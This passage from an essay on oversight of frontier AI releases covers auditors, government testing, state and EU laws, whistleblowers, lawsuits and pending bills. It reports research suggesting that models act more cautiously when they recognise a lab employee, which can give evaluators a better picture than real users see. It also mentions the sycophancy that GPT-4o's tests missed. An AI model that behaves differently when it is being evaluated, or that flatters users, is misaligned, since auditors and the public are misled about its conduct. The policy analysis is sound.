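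The access that lets auditors understand a company can also make them less independent of it. Rotating them every few months would weaken their friendships with staff but waste some of what they had learned. A lab could instead keep one team inside and have a second team, which has never met the staff, review the first team's conclusions.

Auditors may also get a misleading picture from the model itself. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. When told the user worked at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised someone. An auditor who tests a model under her own name could therefore see slightly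 better behaviour than the public will.

### Testing by governments and the industry

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do not depend on the labs for fees. In the United States, the White House reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for which models the framework covers is classified.

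The government may know about threats that no private auditor does, and secrecy makes it easier for a company to hand over a dangerous model. But the public cannot check whether a lab has submitted a model that crossed a classified threshold. The framework gives cautious leaders better information, but it does not restrain a leader determined to release a model, because a company can decline to take part or ignore a bad result.

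*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a stronger industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body that could only publish test results would have less power over labs than FINRA has over brokers.

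### Laws already on the books

No American state law in this area gives regulators a general power to block a model. European law does, although officials would normally use it only after a model is on the market.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
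| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties for developers of general models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

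SB 53 makes a lab's published framework enforceable, so a leader can no longer quietly ignore it. But the lab still writes the framework, and an optimistic leader can write a permissive one. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Sincere overconfidence is therefore no defence if the belief was unreasonable, though a court may struggle to decide what was reasonable when experts disagree so widely.

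The fines are small for companies of this size. A lab with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. Under the European law, the same company could be fined $900 million.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

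The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the act by other means.

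The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. On paper, it therefore has the evidence, independence and power that most other bodies lack. But withdrawal comes too late if attackers have already used the model, and is nearly impossible if the developer has let people download it. The Commission also has less authority over a model that a company uses only internally in California.

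### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

Employees often know about a problem before a board or regulator does. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. If the directors had heard such a warning, they could have asked questions before the breach.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and share these with their officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives boards evidence that a chief executive cannot filter. But labs have gone from a warning to a breach in less than a month this year, so urgent reports would need to reach the board sooner than the quarterly minimum requires.

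The protection leaves out many employees, such as engineers who notice a problem but have no formal responsibility for risk. Others may stay quiet to protect their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect people across the country who report AI dangers.

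Lawsuits can also uncover evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that a company is still responsible when an AI agent acts by itself. If they win, careless releases will become more expensive for every lab. That should influence leaders who understand the risk but profit from taking it. It will do less to sway an overconfident leader, who expects no accident and therefore no lawsuit. Liability also fails for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

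### Bills that would let the government block a model

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, had OpenAI's backing in September, according to Rubio-Licht.
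- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring a regulator's approval before a lab releases a model protects better against an overconfident leader than only letting the regulator object. If the regulator is short of staff or undecided, a lab that needs approval has to wait, but a lab that only needs to avoid an objection can release its model. The drawback of requiring approval is that every weakness of the regulator also causes delay.

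Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, so a bill might need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened quickly, in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher.

### The costs of moving the decision

Delay is the most obvious drawback of outside review. If six companies each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, a regulator would have about three reviews under way at any time. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, so three thorough reviews could occupy a large share of the people qualified to do them. Delay can also be dangerous, because a model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and waiting gives a less careful company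 or country time to catch up.

A regulator under this pressure may settle for a checklist of tests. Labs would then learn which tests count and prepare for those, much as employees learn which procedures their company approves of. OpenAI's test results for the GPT-4o update looked good because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Required tests would also miss any problem their designers had not thought of, and passing them could make a leader more confident.

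The person who gains the power to block a model may also be overconfident. Nothing in the research suggests that power affects only chief executives. A regulator could become too sure of the agency's tests, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China has its own reasons to hope that a model is safe. Trump told reporters that he believed frontier models would "be used for the good". But if a regulator can block models but not order their release, an overoptimistic regulator does no direct harm, because the company's leader can still hold the model back.

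The indirect harm could be considerable, because a leader who expects someone else to catch mistakes may take less care. In the earlier example, suppose the chief executive relaxes her limit from 4% to 6% once the committee has a veto. If she and the committee make some of the same errors, the chance that both approve the 6% model rises from 6% to 13%, not much below the 16% chance when she decided alone with a 4% limit.
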